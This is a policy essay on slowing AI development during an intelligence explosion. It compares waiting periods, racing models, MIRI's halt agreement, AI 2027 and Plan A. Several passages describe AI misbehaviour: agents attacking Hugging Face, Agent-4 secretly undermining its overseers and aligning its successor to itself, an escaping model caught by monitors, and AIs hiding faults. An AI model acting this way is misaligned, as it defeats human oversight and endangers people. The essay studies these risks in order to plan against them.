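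The fuller case for OpenAI's preference is that getting powerful AI sooner is worth it if the AI then develops more slowly. Slower development lets safety researchers experiment on powerful systems, regulators respond to real problems, and the public get used to AI through experience with it. Starting early also helps, on this view, because only a handful of mostly Western companies can build the best models at that stage, their leaders are unusually worried about safety, and training takes so many chips that it is hard to hide. A leading developer should therefore use up any overhang, even if that brings AGI closer. It should also release its systems, since holding them back makes the eventual surprise bigger.

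The claim about the value of time has held up best. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that pausing in 2023 made little sense because the models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to any significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn an enormous amount from today's models.

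Suppose half of AI progress comes from more computing power and half from better software. If AI research stops for six months while chip production continues, developers can quickly recover the half that comes from chips, so the halt adds six months before takeoff but removes about three during it. The halt is worthwhile unless a month during takeoff is worth more than two before it. If Amodei is right, a month in 2026 was worth far more than two in 2023.

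However, the extra time later only helps if developers take it. OpenAI brought powerful AI closer and then paused for weeks in 2026, which is little compared with the years the strategy gave up. Companies also have much more control over when powerful AI arrives than over how fast it improves afterwards. If the technology permits a fast takeoff, a developer that hurries loses preparation time without gaining anything.

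The claim about coordination is harder to judge. Altman and Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace on the day he published it, so it helps that only a few people run the leading companies. But by the end of November 2026 the companies still had no binding limit. Three years earlier, Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever had suggested in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* that developers might collectively agree to cap how much frontier capability grows each year.

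The overhang argument has held up worst. Early releases showed investors how much money there was to make in AI, and much of what they invested went into chips, as Nvidia's soaring revenue shows. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2024 that OpenAI's Altman was also seeking investors for a plan to expand the world's chip production, which could cost trillions of dollars. That plan worked against the goal of reaching AGI while chips were scarce.

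All this spending reduced one kind of overhang and increased another. Developers mostly put new chips to work as they arrived, so no large stock sat idle for somebody to use in one giant training run. That made a sudden jump in training less likely and probably kept progress smoother. But the chips that serve customers today could run automated researchers as soon as good ones exist, so the spending also increased the danger from automated research. Chan and colleagues' estimate of 20 million automated researchers at OpenAI is a measure of this second kind of overhang. With a tenth as many chips, the figure would be two million, and a software-only intelligence explosion would start from a much smaller workforce.

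### What competition does to a lead

A developer that hopes to slow down in the final stages of AI development must be able to do so without falling too far behind its competitors. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) explains that even companies that all want a slowdown may each refuse to go first.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this problem as a race between several teams to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values winning safely at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 0, the teams don't care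 who wins, and if *e* is 1, they consider losing as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everybody knows everybody's capability, and the best team leads the next best by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the runner-up can overtake it only by choosing a level below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth at most *s* − Δ to the runner-up. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The runner-up therefore holds back as long as

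*s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader can maintain a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead and *e* is the enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 80%. Halving the enmity or doubling the lead reduces it to 60%.

If nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*ne*), again up to 1. This table sets *μ* and *e* to 1:

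| Number of teams | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any capabilities | Average chance if everybody knows all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |
| 10 | 90% | 91% |

More teams usually make a disaster more likely because the two strongest are closer in capability. But if the teams hardly mind losing to each other, and each knows only its own capability, a third team can make the race slightly safer, since the best of three is probably stronger than the best of two and can be more cautious. Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that learning how close the race is makes it more dangerous on average. Teams that find out they are in a close race cut corners, which does more harm than the extra caution of teams that find out they are far ahead. The danger also falls as *μ* rises, because the race then depends more on skill than on corner-cutting.

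The model doesn't include calendar time, so it can't predict how long takeoff will last. But in it a team gets ahead by doing less safety work, so racing leaves less time to check the AI that wins. The model's result about information is a reason to be careful with OpenAI's decision to publish a measure of its models' progress, because the race could get more dangerous if companies learn only how close their rivals are. Publishing the measure makes more sense if it leads to a shared limit. The model doesn't cover evaluators' reports on how careful a rival is, which are a different kind of information.

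It also assumes, unrealistically, that there is one race with one winner, that every team knows exactly how risky its AI is, and that safety always slows a team down. Real companies release many models, and customers avoid products that misbehave. Some overconfident developers may race without realising how much risk they are taking.

Amodei's main objection to this picture would be that companies copy good behaviour. In his November essay, he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in it. He calls this a "Race to the Top", but admits that it works best for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. This sort of imitation is plausible for practices that attract staff and are easy to adopt, but much less plausible for giving up several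 months of progress, which a slower takeoff requires.

### Amodei's two essays

In September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. He thought AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also thought a group of agents as misaligned as the ones that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, might be able to take over the whole internet within six to twelve months.

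He proposed three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access its employees have. Then companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and governments would try to coordinate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. The other steps, according to Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026), would involve capability thresholds, budgets for computing power and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement negotiated with Beijing. Il Foglio points out that the first step binds the company making the promise, while the other two also bind its competitors.

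The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that companies should set voluntary standards in parallel with legislation, because laws take time and AI is moving fast. David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, replied that Amodei and Altman should simply "go ahead". In the post, reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he argued that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly at the frontier and don't need anybody's permission to slow down.

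The racing model suggests that Sacks is right about the two companies together but not about each one alone. If the pair are far ahead of everyone else, they can be very cautious together without being overtaken. But Anthropic's small lead over OpenAI limits how cautious it can be alone. The two would have to agree to slow down together, which American law makes difficult. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that courts could regard such a deal as competitors agreeing to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing exemptions give only partial protection. Sacks opposes suspending antitrust law for this purpose, so he is in effect asking each company to take the whole competitive loss by itself.

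Pacing rules could protect the companies that asked for them from competition. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that only rich, established developers could afford to comply. Amodei's November proposal partly answers this objection because, according to Mynavi News, it covers only companies building AI at or near the frontier. But a small company that caught up would still face the cost of complying just as it became a serious competitor.

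That proposal has five parts. Companies would assess risks before training a frontier model, using it internally or releasing it, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block releases and internal use. Independent evaluators would have access to every frontier developer. Developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable frontier model to improve later models, and an agency could extend this wait substantially. Finally, the authorities could block models that reached certain capability levels without matching safeguards.

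Anthropic adopted a shorter wait as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei admits that this is short, but he thinks it is still useful. *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026) quotes his explanation that the wait prevents "the tightest version of the RSI loop", in which a new model starts improving the next one immediately, and gives human researchers more time to study the new model first.

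Anthropic moved the start of pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The Straits Times reports that no safety incident prompted the delay, and that the delay helped Anthropic assign more people to security and fix over 18,000 problems in its internal systems.

### What a waiting period does to speed

Let *L* be the time AI research takes to double its own output, and *W* the length of the wait. If all work on the next model stopped during the wait, each cycle would take *L* + *W* instead of *L*, so progress would run at *L*/(*L* + *W*) of its former speed. A 14-day wait would slow progress by about 13% if a cycle took 90 days, by half if it took 14 days, and by more than 80% if it took 3 days.

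This exaggerates the effect, because work doesn't stop. Under Anthropic's rule, researchers can keep using the previous model. A better approximation is that models which have already served their wait do the research, so that progress at any time depends on how good AI was *W* days earlier:

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*(*t* − *W*).

The growth rate *g* then satisfies *g* = *k*e^(−*gW*), where *k* is the growth rate without a wait. The table shows how much slower progress would be under each assumption.

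| Cycle without a wait | 14-day wait, all work stops | 14-day wait, older models carry on | 60-day wait, all work stops | 60-day wait, older models carry on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 13% | 9% | 40% | 28% |
| 14 days | 50% | 36% | 81% | 65% |
| 3 days | 82% | 66% | 95% | 86% |

On either assumption, a wait has little effect at today's pace but a large effect in an intelligence explosion. This is useful because nobody has to measure the acceleration or decide whether it has crossed a threshold. A wait also guarantees other people a minimum amount of time. OpenAI took 38 days after the Hugging Face attack to announce its first new controls, and METR spent 11 weeks assessing Anthropic. A 90-day wait would have covered both, a 60-day wait only the first, and a 14-day wait neither.

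The arithmetic leaves out several things. People still do much of the research, so today's slowdown is probably smaller than the table suggests. Ideas may also pile up during the wait, making the next model a bigger step with more new behaviour to study at once. A developer could spread its gains over many small updates, none of which clearly advances the frontier. Companies that don't adopt the rule would continue at full speed. Because Anthropic's rule exempts alignment and security work, the company has to decide which research counts as safety, and Tech Trenches complains that Anthropic makes this decision itself.

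Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, estimated the delay with a fuller model. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait starting in January 2027 would postpone full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. This generously assumes that the wait applies to every incremental improvement. If Anthropic kept its 14-day rule throughout takeoff, the delays would be about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. The figures are very uncertain, but they fit the table's main lesson that short waits cause delays of weeks.

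He estimates that the six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. The effect is small mainly because other research continues during the delay, including small-scale work on the next model. The delay may still have been worthwhile, because Anthropic used the time to protect its models' weights from theft and improve alignment. But a developer that wants to slow takeoff has to restrict research as well as training.

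### A limit on how far AI outstrips people

Altman and Brockman published their essay on the same day as Amodei's second one. Their first principle is to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but they don't propose a speed. The limit would rise as confidence in safety methods increases and as people become more capable. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman expects monitoring and alignment to limit progress in the near term, and says that society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people AI should be. He called this a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot.

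As Reece points out, Amodei is more concerned with how fast AI advances, and Altman and Brockman with how much smarter than us it should be allowed to get. Their proposals would work better together, because a developer could observe a waiting period and still eventually build an AI nobody understands, or comply with a ceiling but reach the permitted level in a few weeks, before anyone has studied the systems along the way.

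OpenAI favours measuring the ceiling with perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of eight is, on average, as unsure about the next word or piece of a word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. The measure is smooth and fairly objective, provided that everyone tests their models on the same text. But OpenAI hasn't explained how to translate a given distance above human ability into a perplexity score. Perplexity also captures little of what reinforcement learning and tools add afterwards, which is probably where much of the recent acceleration came from. A developer might stay under a perplexity limit while its agents became far more capable, so the choice of the other tests matters at least as much.

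### Too little, or too much

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks Anthropic's offer is almost worthless. In Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he assumes that Anthropic will be unable to stop its AI after six more generations of Claude. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, and he says even this assumes that no progress happens and no overhang builds up during the waits. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to driving towards the Grand Canyon in thick fog at 50 kilometres an hour instead of 90. He now thinks 85 is a fairer figure than 50, and that the driver should stop the car.

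Häggström also objects that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days but won't adopt them unless competitors do. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever its rivals do. This argument is convincing if Anthropic's own work is the main source of the danger, but weaker if OpenAI would build a similar system a few months later, since stopping alone might then delay the danger by only those months. Even that would be a longer delay than Anthropic's present rule provides.

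Lifland's criticism is more moderate. He supports mandatory tests, risk assessments and embedded evaluators, calls waiting periods promising, and thinks even the 14-day version is good practice for a longer one. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* describes the general idea as "building the brakes", so that people can slow down if they get stronger evidence that they must. Lifland would rather cap the computing power used for AI research than block models that lack adequate safeguards. He doesn't see how officials using today's risk assessment methods could avoid contested judgements about safety, and chips are presumably easier to count. He would go much further than Amodei and pause AI research as soon as possible while seeking an international deal.

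Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional and works at OpenAI, worries about the opposite mistake. He made his argument earlier in November, before Amodei proposed the waiting period. He compares AI that helps build AI to ironworkers using iron to make more iron and railways carrying the materials for more railways. Ball wants laws to keep people in practical control of AI development, and he supports embedded evaluators, incident reports and audits. But he sees almost no evidence that AI is developing its successors by itself. He opposes banning its use as a research tool, partly because developers need capable AI to monitor agents, improve security and study alignment.

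This objection mostly doesn't apply to a 14-day wait that exempts safety work. A 90-day wait that an agency could extend without a stated maximum would be closer to the ban Ball fears. However, he accepts that AI used only as a tool could bring faster progress in the coming year than anyone has yet seen, and greater danger. People can stay in charge and still not have time to understand what they are in charge of, so his own forecast is a reason to consider some limit on speed.

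How long a wait should be depends mainly on how long alignment will take. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks that making the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably need China's agreement. By Lifland's estimates, the waiting period Amodei wants Congress to impose would add less than half a year, compared with the year or two Amodei hoped for.

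## Plans written for an intelligence explosion

The AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, considers a delay of a few months inadequate because it thinks most of the takeoff could happen in that time. In its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its own research. Within months in 2027, its AI becomes better at coding than any person, then outdoes the best AI researchers, then becomes superintelligent. By autumn, its model Agent-4 is quietly undermining its overseers and preparing to shape its successor, Agent-5. A committee of executives and officials has to decide immediately whether to keep using Agent-4 while a Chinese rival catches up.

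AI 2027 has two endings and recommends neither. If the committee keeps using Agent-4, its successor Agent-5 serves Agent-4's goals, and AI eventually wipes out humanity. If the committee shuts Agent-4 down, researchers train models whose reasoning people can read, and humanity survives, but a few people end up controlling a superintelligence. The committee learns of Agent-4's fault in October, the next system could be ready by December, and nobody has prepared a response, so the outcome depends on one hurried vote. Other plans for very fast progress differ mainly in what people should do before such a vote.

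### Stopping before AI can do the research

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes preventing an intelligence explosion. The four researchers, all at MIRI, think AI that automates AI research could produce substantially superhuman systems within months or a few years, and that nobody can reliably predict which model will be the first able to do it.

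Under one draft agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run of more than 10^24 operations (individual calculations). Some 2025 models used more than that, including DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. People could go on using existing models.

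A limit on training alone would not last, because better algorithms cut the operations needed to reach a given ability by about two-thirds each year. After just over four years, a run small enough to need no approval could match the model that the largest permitted run would produce today. If automated research made algorithms improve ten times as fast, this would take about five months. The MIRI researchers therefore also want to ban research that advances general AI, and want the ban in place before AI can do that research. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, so they think interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies could detect most violations.

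The halt could last decades. It would end when alignment research had a years-long record of success, experts agreed that the methods worked, and a cautious, globally monitored project was ready to resume development. All countries would have to join eventually. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by the United States and China alone would last perhaps a couple of years.

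### Slowing down at the level of top experts

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends a scenario it calls Plan A, in which the United States and China agree to ban rapid intelligence explosions and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

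The two governments put an estimated 98.5% of AI chips in data centres that both can inspect. Companies publish how they train frontier models, but their customers' conversations stay private. The governments then raise a shared limit on AI capability step by step, while companies in other countries catch up. The governments pause in the mid-2030s, when AI matches the best human experts in every field.

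Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the scenario, explains why the plan would stop at that level. The AI would be similar enough to today's that current alignment methods might roughly work. If they didn't, people could probably still contain it with guarded data centres, connections too slow to smuggle out a model's weights, and monitoring by AIs from rival companies and countries, though these measures wouldn't contain a superintelligence. The AI would also be able to do a great deal of alignment research. That level is therefore roughly the most useful AI that people can contain without trusting it.

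In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says that a few months of this research would probably not be enough. Researchers may have to stop and restart training several times, and a misaligned AI may hide its faults until it no longer needs to. He thinks a billion trustworthy AIs, thinking a hundred times faster than people, could plausibly solve the problem in a few years.

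A commenter on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* notes that in the earlier scenario, Agent-4 takes two months to align its successor with itself. The two claims are compatible, because Agent-4 can trust its own work, whereas people would have to check work by AIs that might be deceiving them. The length of the pause therefore depends mostly on how fast people can check the research, and adding AI researchers would do little to shorten it.

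Delay has its own dangers, so Plan A doesn't stop at that level for good. Arms control treaties tend to collapse after a few decades at best. China or America might hide the remaining 1.5% of chips and use them to build a dangerous system, which the project estimates would take more than ten years. Better chips and algorithms would eventually let small groups train dangerous AI. The project therefore wants to finish within a decade or two, though it would extend the pause if alignment remained unsolved.

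The estimate of more than ten years for a hidden project depends on progress being continuous relative to inputs. A commenter defending the project's model argues that new designs needing far less computing power than frontier systems have historically been rare. That agrees with AI Impacts' findings, but such designs would have to stay rare for a decade while billions of AIs look for them. Scher and colleagues don't rely on this, because their agreement would ban the search for better designs.

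### Deals backed by the threat of destruction

A state that fears its rival's AI could also threaten to sabotage it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, warn that automated research could fit a decade of AI development into a year. They expect any state that tries to dominate the world this way to face cyberattacks or even missile strikes on its data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction, and argue that the AI powers are already in this position. To make it stable, they want states to agree on how a confrontation would escalate, build data centres away from cities and allow inspections. They also want states to keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and to compete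 economically in the meantime.

This approach requires a state to recognise a bid for dominance in time to stop it. METR had access to Anthropic's confidential data and still could not determine whether the company had crossed its own acceleration threshold in July 2026. A foreign intelligence service would know less. It might act too late if it waited for certainty, or start a war over ordinary commercial research if it acted on suspicion.

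Plan A also uses the threat of destruction, but only to enforce an agreement both sides have signed. America would build its new data centres in places such as Mongolia, where China could destroy them without attacking American soil, and China would build its own in places such as Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular permission from the other to keep running. If the deal broke down, both sides would lose the computing power they had added since signing it.

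Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that the longer Plan A's deal lasts, the faster an intelligence explosion would be if a country broke it. Under Plan A, software progress pauses around 2030 while the stock of chips keeps growing, by about 100 times by 2033 and another 100 times by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would therefore take about two weeks in 2033 and about 14 hours in 2040. A country that broke the deal could also immediately use published algorithms that the governments had judged too dangerous to run.

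The other country would have to detect the violation, be willing to destroy the chips and succeed in doing so, all within that time. In September, OpenAI's monitors detected an escaping model within 15 minutes, but a government planning to cheat would try to disable the monitors first. Ensuring that the other country is willing to attack is even harder. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that attacks expects to be attacked in return, but the country enforcing this deal would expect to lose its own data centres. It would probably also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the economy. If its leader hesitated for a few days, it could lose anyway.

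Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems launch the attack without human approval as the stock of chips grows. That would solve the problem of hesitation, but it would give AI control of weapons before people had worked out how to align it. Forethought leans towards a better alternative, in which governments freeze chip production and let software improve slowly, so that a broken deal would lead to a slower explosion. AI would then have to improve through designs whose reasoning is harder to read, and software leaks more easily to hidden projects. But governments could add chips later if this proved too dangerous, whereas persuading them to destroy chips they had already built would be very hard.

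### One country or one company

According to 80,000 Hours, the AI Futures Project gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo thinks that even if it happened, there would be about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. The project's fallback is Plan B, which Lifland would use only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race. America would then end the pause he recommends and resume development as slowly as it could without losing the race, while looking for ways to slow China down.

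Plan B uses much of the same preparation, including chip tracking, security, and government staff who understand AI, but its safety depends on the size of America's lead. Kokotajlo now thinks America should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. He argues that Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, so slowing American developers would slow Chinese ones too. If he is right, America could take longer under Plan B than its present lead suggests.

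Josh Clymer, an AI safety researcher, wrote *Planning for extreme AI risks* (2025) for a single developer that has no government to rely on. His imaginary company, Magma, takes safety seriously but has competitors close behind. Clymer recommends that Magma improve its models aggressively until they substantially speed up its own research. Until then, it puts most of its safety effort into warning the public about the risks, getting ready to have AI do safety research, and building extreme security. Once its models are that capable, Magma tries to hand safety research over to AIs that are better at it than people and can be trusted with it. If that looks impossible, Magma can try to bring about a long pause by all developers, or give up its own position to slow the race.

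Of these plans, this one is the most realistic about who will be making decisions if governments do nothing, and it is probably the most dangerous. Magma's early scaling adds to the pressure on its rivals, as OpenAI's early releases did, and is worthwhile only if Magma later uses its lead to work on safety. Anthropic has weakened its promise to pause, which makes it hard to be confident that a real company in Magma's position would use its lead that way.

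### Preparing institutions

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, a researcher at Forethought, argue that AI could produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Even if AI stayed aligned, governments would face new weapons of mass destruction, attempts to use AI to seize power, a race for resources in space, and the question of whether digital minds deserve moral consideration. Governments would have only months to make decisions that earlier societies had decades to consider.

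MacAskill and Moorhouse think many problems can wait until AI can help solve them, but not those where the opportunity to act closes early. For example, better advice will come too late if somebody has already used AI to seize power. They would therefore start now on preventing extreme concentrations of power, writing rules for space and digital minds, and getting good AI advisers into government before it faces the hardest decisions. Their argument depends less on an intelligence explosion than the other plans do, because they expect very fast technological progress even if AI research doesn't speed itself up.

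Chan and colleagues respond to a similar concern with three priorities for governments. The first is visibility. Developers would report standard indicators of research automation, and licensed auditors might test models before internal use or work inside the companies. The second is the ability to constrain an explosion, which could mean limiting how much capabilities may rise in a given period, keeping some automated research on isolated networks, and preparing procedures to pause particular work in a data centre. Governments would also develop verification tools, share warnings with each other and rehearse a crisis in war games. The third is adaptation, through faster government decisions, emergency plans, medical defences and legal limits on how officials use AI.

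Chan and colleagues propose something less drastic than a halt, but they put off the most difficult decision by not saying which measure to use at what speed. Their emphasis on measurement is reasonable because data on computing budgets and research effort would improve that decision, and developers could start reporting the data immediately.

### The plans compared

| Plan | Assumed speed | Ready beforehand | Trigger | Who acts | In place of learning from public use | If progress is gradual |
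|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Expert coder to superintelligence within a year | Almost nothing | Signs that Agent-4 is misaligned | Company and government committee | Retraining models with readable reasoning | The forecast is wrong, and the committee has more time |
| Plan A | A year or so without a deal; about a decade with one | Chip tracking, inspections, means of destroying chips | The deal, then AI at top-expert level | America and China, later others | Published research, contained AI doing alignment work | Verification costs and some delay, with a dangerous stock of chips |
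| Plan B | As for Plan A | Security, a lead over China | Talks fail and China races | American government | Testing and safety research during the slowdown | More time than expected |
| MIRI researchers' agreement | Months to a few years after automation | Chip tracking, research bans, enforcement | Signing, before dangerous AI exists | Coalition led by America and China | Study of existing and small models | Decades of lost benefits |
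| *Superintelligence Strategy* | A decade of progress in a year | Intelligence, means of sabotage, chip controls | A rival's bid for dominance | Rival states | Spying and inspections | No clear bid to deter; chip controls still useful |
| Clymer's Magma | Rapid once AI does research | Security, AI-run safety research, public warnings | AI greatly speeds up research | One developer | Internal safety research by AI | Early scaling gains little safety |
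| MacAskill and Moorhouse | A century of progress in a decade | Rules and institutions | None; start now | Governments, researchers | Deliberation in advance, AI advisers | Most preparation still useful |
| Chan and colleagues | Years of progress in months | Reporting, ways to constrain, emergency plans | Measured signs of acceleration | Governments | Mandatory reports, auditors, war games | Modest costs |
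| OpenAI | Gradual steps | Tests and safeguards for each release | Danger levels set by OpenAI | OpenAI | Nothing; restricted release as danger grows | Works as intended |
| Google DeepMind | No large jumps relative to inputs; possibly very fast | Methods for the next several scales | Alert thresholds | Google | Frequent tests, AI-assisted safety work | Works as intended |

### Evidence that only stronger systems provide

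An early halt stops researchers from studying stronger AI. Amodei's objection to a pause in 2023 may also apply to a halt today. If superintelligence has problems that no current model has, decades of work on current models might not solve them.

The MIRI researchers reply that nobody knows at what point AI becomes dangerous, so waiting for better evidence risks passing that point. Waiting also makes a halt harder to enforce. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control everyone who runs it, which is much more invasive than controlling training. In the meantime, chips spread and states may build secret facilities.

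The point about enforcement is the strongest part of the reply. But their conditions for ending the halt are in tension with their view of alignment. They expect far harder alignment problems to appear only at advanced capabilities, so success with weaker models couldn't show that researchers had solved them. That evidence would have to come from the monitored project that resumes development, so the halt postpones the first critical try but doesn't remove it. The halt could still be very valuable if researchers used the time to build methods that don't depend on trial and error.

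Plan A goes further up the scale before it stops, so researchers could study AI as capable as the best human experts, but people would have to contain systems that may be scheming against them. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* summarises the benefit of publishing the research as "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that". Publication would help with faults that at least one developer can observe, but not much with Kokotajlo's hidden failures, which no developer sees.

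### Preparing for the wrong system, or for a slower one

A plan written today may not suit the AI that developers eventually build. The MIRI researchers measure danger by the number of operations used to train a model, but since late 2024 developers have gained much of their progress by using more computing power when a model answers. The researchers acknowledge this and say their agreement would probably be sufficient if governments adopted it soon, but could become inadequate if they waited. Negotiators could also change the training thresholds. Clymer's preparations face the same difficulty, since a method for getting safety research out of today's language models might not work on a different design.

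Preparation is most valuable when it doesn't depend on a particular design. Security against theft, staff who understand AI and reliable data on how much faster research is going would be useful for almost any system. Fist, Khan and colleagues choose measures on this basis in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They want each measure to be cheap or clearly beneficial even if automated research turns out not to be dangerous, and to avoid slowing the spread of existing AI. If research automation crossed a dangerous threshold, they would encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest research to safety and to spreading the benefits of AI they already have. They aren't certain that pacing is worthwhile, which makes their support for preparation more persuasive.

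Being wrong about speed does much more harm if the plan is a halt. A reader of Astral Codex Ten objects that if AI would only have produced some useful inventions, slowing it down would make the world worse for no reason. Another would like Plan A better if it included more on the possibility that self-improvement stalls. The essay they were answering concedes that its author is "wrong about everything" if we can expect only modest progress. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group are "not exactly de-growthers", and in their scenario the economy roughly doubles every year during the slowdown. But that growth comes from the AI itself, so the reply is convincing only if AI is as powerful as the group expects.

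Forethought raises a worse possibility. A shortage of computing power for experiments might be enough to prevent an intelligence explosion. Plan A would remove that shortage by building thousands of times more chips, so a broken deal could cause an explosion that would not otherwise have happened. But for somebody who is 99% sure that the default path ends in extinction, the extra chips can hardly make things worse. The case for Plan A therefore depends on how dangerous the alternative is, and Plan A rates that danger higher than many of the people it needs to persuade do.

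### Powers that outlast the emergency

Any government able to stop an intelligence explosion could misuse that ability. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed rule could let a government slow every company except a favoured one. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post expects the United States to take over AI companies, arguing that it already has the legal powers, that voters dislike the companies, and that a president who believed in superintelligence would be unlikely to leave it in private hands. The commenter complains that Plan A doesn't address this.

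Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would centralise AI infrastructure and require governments to track researchers. They argue that the present path is worse, because if a company built an aligned superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. As safeguards, they suggest narrow powers, control shared among several countries, and publicity. Their comparison is fair if superintelligence is close. If it is decades away, the agreement would create the surveillance long before the danger it is meant to prevent, and officials who wanted to keep their powers would have an incentive to say the danger was near.

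Plan A spreads power more widely. There is no single global regulator, several companies reach the frontier, and anyone can read what values a developer trains into its models. Forethought worries about the balance of power between states, because China would catch up on algorithms and nearly catch up on chips. If the deal then failed and nobody destroyed the data centres, China could win the race, and Forethought thinks that would probably produce a single global dictator. It still judges that Plan A lowers the risk of AI takeover by more than it raises this risk of dictatorship.

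Chan and colleagues propose some protection against governments abusing AI at home. Governments would have to show the public what instructions their AI systems follow, and citizens would get timely access to AI good enough to detect and challenge unlawful uses. Legislators could also make emergency powers expire unless independent measurements showed that AI research was still accelerating. Expiry dates would work better for domestic rules than for an international halt, since a rival that knew the date could prepare to race as soon as it passed.
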